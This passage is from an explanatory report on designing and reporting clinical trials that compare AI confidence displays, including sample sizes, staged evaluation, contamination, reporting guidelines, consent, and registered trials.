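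Underreliance is harder to measure precisely. The 35 clinicians in each group would also see 180 correct answers each, but with the same correlation of 0.05, their 6,300 decisions would provide only about as much information as 630 independent ones. If clinicians reject about 5% of correct advice, the trial could estimate the change in that rate to within roughly 2.4 percentage points either way. A rise of 1.1 points was enough to cancel the benefit in the first example, and detecting that would take about 370 clinicians per group. A trial with 35 per group could therefore show a clear fall in overreliance but miss an equally important rise in underreliance.

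The trial would need a much smaller sample if each clinician used both displays, in random order and with different cases, because each person's habits would affect both sides of the comparison. But clinicians who see the percentages first may learn which kinds of cases are difficult for the tool, and remember this when they switch to the display without percentages.

The mix of errors also matters. In the earlier example of head scans, with 5% prevalence and 90% sensitivity and specificity, 200 scans would include 19 false flags and one missed bleed. The trial would show how radiologists handle false alarms but provide almost no evidence about false reassurance. Collecting 353 missed bleeds per group would take more than 70,000 scans in each, even before allowing for correlation, so false reassurance has to be studied in a simulation.

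### From comprehension test to clinical trial

The first and cheapest step is to show each display to clinicians and patients and ask them what it means and what they would do next. A display like the sleep apnoea tool's "30.9%, low risk" could fail this test before anyone spends money on a trial. Fifty people are enough to find serious problems. If 40 of them understand a display, the true share of people who would understand it is probably between 67% and 89%.

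The next step is a simulation with past or invented cases, in which researchers can include as many errors as they need. Lester and colleagues used errors the model had made. At the model's natural error rate, each pharmacist would have had to check about 1,300 images to see 20 errors.

However, adding errors can make the confidence score inaccurate. If researchers select equal numbers of right and wrong answers that a calibrated tool scored at 90%, answers with that score will be right only half the time in the trial, and a participant who learns to ignore the score has learned something false about the real tool. Researchers can avoid this by choosing cases by score alone. With 100 cases scored at 60% and 100 at 95%, a calibrated tool makes about 45 errors in 200, and both scores remain accurate. Only about 5 of those errors have high confidence scores, so a study of confident mistakes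 would need a larger set.

In silent running, the tool processes current patients' data, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. This shows how often the tool is wrong at that hospital, whether its scores are calibrated, and how many low-confidence warnings a doctor would see per shift. It can't show how much doctors would rely on the output, because they don't see it. Brodeur and colleagues did something similar in the Boston clinic with part of the chatbot AMIE's output, storing its management plans without showing them to patients or doctors. Evaluators later compared these with the doctors' plans, without knowing which were which, and found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

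A small supervised stage can then find problems with live use. In the same study, a doctor watched every AMIE conversation and could stop it because of a risk of harm to the patient or others, severe distress about the interaction, possible clinical harm, or a request from the patient. The doctor corrected any errors with the patient immediately afterwards. None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, which is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 3%. This kind of study can prepare for a comparison of displays, but it can't make that comparison itself because every patient used the same system.

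The last stage is a randomised trial in ordinary care, with the errors the tool makes in normal use. Doctors don't need to record a diagnosis before they see the output, because randomisation makes the groups similar in how often they would have agreed with the tool anyway. A difference in agreement between the groups therefore reflects the display. Requiring an initial diagnosis would give more detail about who changed their mind, but it would also change how doctors work.

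### Contamination, learning, fatigue and updates

Randomising patients would be efficient, but the same radiologist would then see percentages on some scans and not on others. A radiologist who has learned that faint spots usually score 60% can apply that knowledge to scans without a score, so those scans are no longer a fair comparison. Randomising clinicians avoids this problem, but colleagues still share screens and discuss cases, and a number copied into a report can reach doctors in the other group.

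Randomising whole hospitals limits that spread but requires a considerably larger trial. If each hospital contributed 200 wrong-advice cases and the correlation within a hospital was 0.02, each group would need nine hospitals and about 1,800 wrong-advice cases. Randomising hospitals makes more sense when the display appears in the shared record or on the patient's phone, but randomising clinicians is probably better when only one radiologist sees it.

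Clinicians' use of a tool also changes with practice. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which adherence to guidelines rose continuously over two weeks of using an AI tool. A trial that measured only the first week might reject a display that people need time to learn. Conversely, if a tool marks 40% of its results "low confidence", doctors may read the first few warnings carefully but ignore them by the second month. Researchers should plan in advance to compare early and late periods, and check whether doctors still respond to low-confidence results at the end of the trial.

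The model should not change during the trial. If the developer has to correct a safety problem, all groups should receive the new version on the same day, and the researchers should check its calibration again. Models now change so quickly that the developer may retire the tested one before a two-year trial ends. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* used written cases that described an AI without naming a model, so the results don't depend on one version, but an imaginary tool makes no natural errors. A trial with a real tool will stay useful for longer if its report gives the tool's error rate and calibration, so readers can judge whether a newer model is similar.

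### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Three guidelines cover studies of medical AI. Each lists what researchers should report, and none prescribes a design.

*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI, 15 items that a trial protocol should cover in addition to the general SPIRIT checklist. The protocol should state the version of the algorithm, what it outputs, how that output will contribute to decisions, and any plans to analyse errors. The paper's explanation of these items includes an example close to an uncertainty display. If a skin cancer tool gives a percentage, the protocol should say how users should interpret it and at what threshold they should act, such as removing a lesion when the probability is above 80%. It should also describe the training users receive.

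*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out CONSORT-AI, which applies to the finished trial. Most of its 14 items have counterparts in SPIRIT-AI. It adds that researchers should report whether the AI system's version changed during the trial and whether people used the output differently than planned.

DECIDE-AI covers the small, early studies in real care that come before a large trial. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) describes its 27 items. DECIDE-AI is the most relevant of the three to displays because it has researchers report how they presented the output to users, and suggests including an image. Researchers also report how often users agreed with the tool, why they departed from it, and how their performance changed with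 experience. Comparison groups are optional at this stage, and developers may adjust the tool between rounds if they report the changes.

None of the AI-specific items in the three guidelines requires teams to report what matters most about a confidence display, which is the calibration of the displayed number and separate rates of following right and wrong advice. The DECIDE-AI group discussed users' trust but left it out because there was no accepted way to measure it. The experts behind SPIRIT-AI had only seven published AI trials to learn from, and they excluded systems that keep learning during use. The guidelines are still current, though, and an October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, recommends all three. It also argues that researchers should start documenting how clinicians override a model before they have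 established its accuracy.

A team testing displays could fill the gaps by publishing a screenshot of the display each group saw, a chart of the tool's calibration at the trial hospitals, and a table of decisions split by whether the tool was right.

### Planted errors and consent

Researchers should plant errors only in simulations. A false "no bleed" on a real patient's scan could kill someone, and a live trial will include the tool's own errors anyway. Participants in a simulation will look for planted errors if they know about them. In the eardrum study, participants weren't told beforehand that the AI was fictional. An ethics committee could reasonably allow this if the researchers explain everything afterwards, so that no one leaves believing an invented answer.

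A trial can reasonably hide the confidence score from one group, even though the software has already calculated it, because it isn't clear that either group gets worse care. Experiments on showing scores have had mixed results so far, and a display can make people reject good advice. Hiding the score would be harder to justify if silent running showed that the tool is usually wrong when its score is low. In that case, all groups should have some protection for the most doubtful results, such as automatic review by a second doctor, and the trial can compare displays for the rest.

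The trial collects data about clinicians' decisions, so they are research participants too, as Vasey and colleagues concluded. They need to know who will see their individual error rates. A radiologist who fears that an employer or a lawyer could obtain them may refuse to join or practise more defensively during the trial.

Patients in AI trials often learn little about the AI. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined consent forms from 114 trials on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov:

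| Finding | Forms |
|---|---|
| Didn't disclose the type of AI or its use | 66 (58%) |
| Didn't mention risks | 21 (18%) |
| Mentioned operational or technical risks | 3 (3%) |
| Were both short and readable enough | 16 (14%) |
| Included a visual aid | 13 (11%) |
| Let patients choose what happens to their data if they withdraw | 4 (4%) |

The third row is probably the most relevant to diagnostic uncertainty, although 21 forms mentioned clinical risks, and some of those may have included wrong results. Only one of the 13 visual aids explained what the AI does. The readability standard was also lenient, since it allowed text at about a first-year college reading level.

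Su and colleagues suggest that forms for riskier trials were harder to read, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant and only three trials counted as high-risk. The forms on the registry may also differ from those that patients signed, and the study didn't test how well people understood them.

They propose a checklist of minimum requirements under five headings:

- **The AI.** Its type, role and degree of autonomy, and how care will differ from usual.
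- **Risks and benefits.** Clinical, privacy and algorithmic risks, as prominent as the benefits, along with what remains uncertain and how the researchers will monitor it.
- **Readability.** At most 15,000 characters (about ten minutes' reading), simpler language for high-risk trials, and at least one visual aid that the researchers have tested for comprehension.
- **Data.** What the trial collects, who can use it, and a choice about what happens after withdrawal.
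- **Continuing support.** Updates if the AI changes, several ways to ask questions, and staff who can explain the AI.

Four experts, three in medicine and one in law, rated the checklist. They gave the data requirements 4.9 out of 5 on average and the readability requirements 3.7. The checklist would improve most of the forms in the study. It asks about uncertainty in the system as a whole, however, and a patient in a trial of displays also needs to know about uncertainty in their own result. The form could say: "The software sometimes gives wrong answers. Every doctor in this study gets the same answer from it, but some also see how sure it is. We don't know yet which way leads to better decisions." (In a trial with an abstention group, the second sentence would have to say that some doctors see no answer when the software is unsure.)

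### Trials now registered

At least two registered trials vary the display and keep the source of the advice the same. In UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians assess written cases with AI predictions that are sometimes accurate and sometimes misleading. The trial varies whether the prediction comes with a 95% confidence interval, and whether clinicians see the AI's probability or an updated version of their own probability. Every participant sees the different versions.

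According to Tundra Space, a site that republishes trial records, the standard version shows a percentage for each diagnosis, such as "Acute Myocardial Infarction: 68%", and the three main reasons for it. The alternative hides that percentage and uses the AI's evidence to update the doctor's own probability, as a blood test result would. This could correct the underweighting of AI evidence seen in the chest X-ray experiment, but it could also count shared evidence twice. A doctor who has already considered a heart tracing shouldn't update fully on an AI that read the same tracing.

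Clinicians in UCSF's trial will give a new probability and then choose tests and treatments, so the results should show whether a display changes decisions as well as beliefs. The results will depend heavily on how wide the researchers make the intervals around the misleading predictions, because a wide interval would give clinicians reason to doubt the prediction, while a narrow one would make the error more convincing.

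The other trial, at Rigshospitalet in Denmark, is about premature birth. Decentrialz, another trial-listing site, reports that doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology will assess written cases with ultrasound images. The AI's answer appears either as a label ("preterm" or "term") or as an individual risk. The main question is which version brings doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy. This outcome is useful, but a doctor can become better calibrated without making better decisions, for example by feeling less sure about the same wrong answers.

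Other interventions also aim to reduce errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of nudges meant to stop doctors from deferring to a language model. A hospital that wants fewer errors would need to know whether a confidence score works better than a simple prompt to think again.

Both registered trials use written cases, so neither can measure patient outcomes. Their listed comparisons also don't include a frequency statement, a prediction set or abstention.
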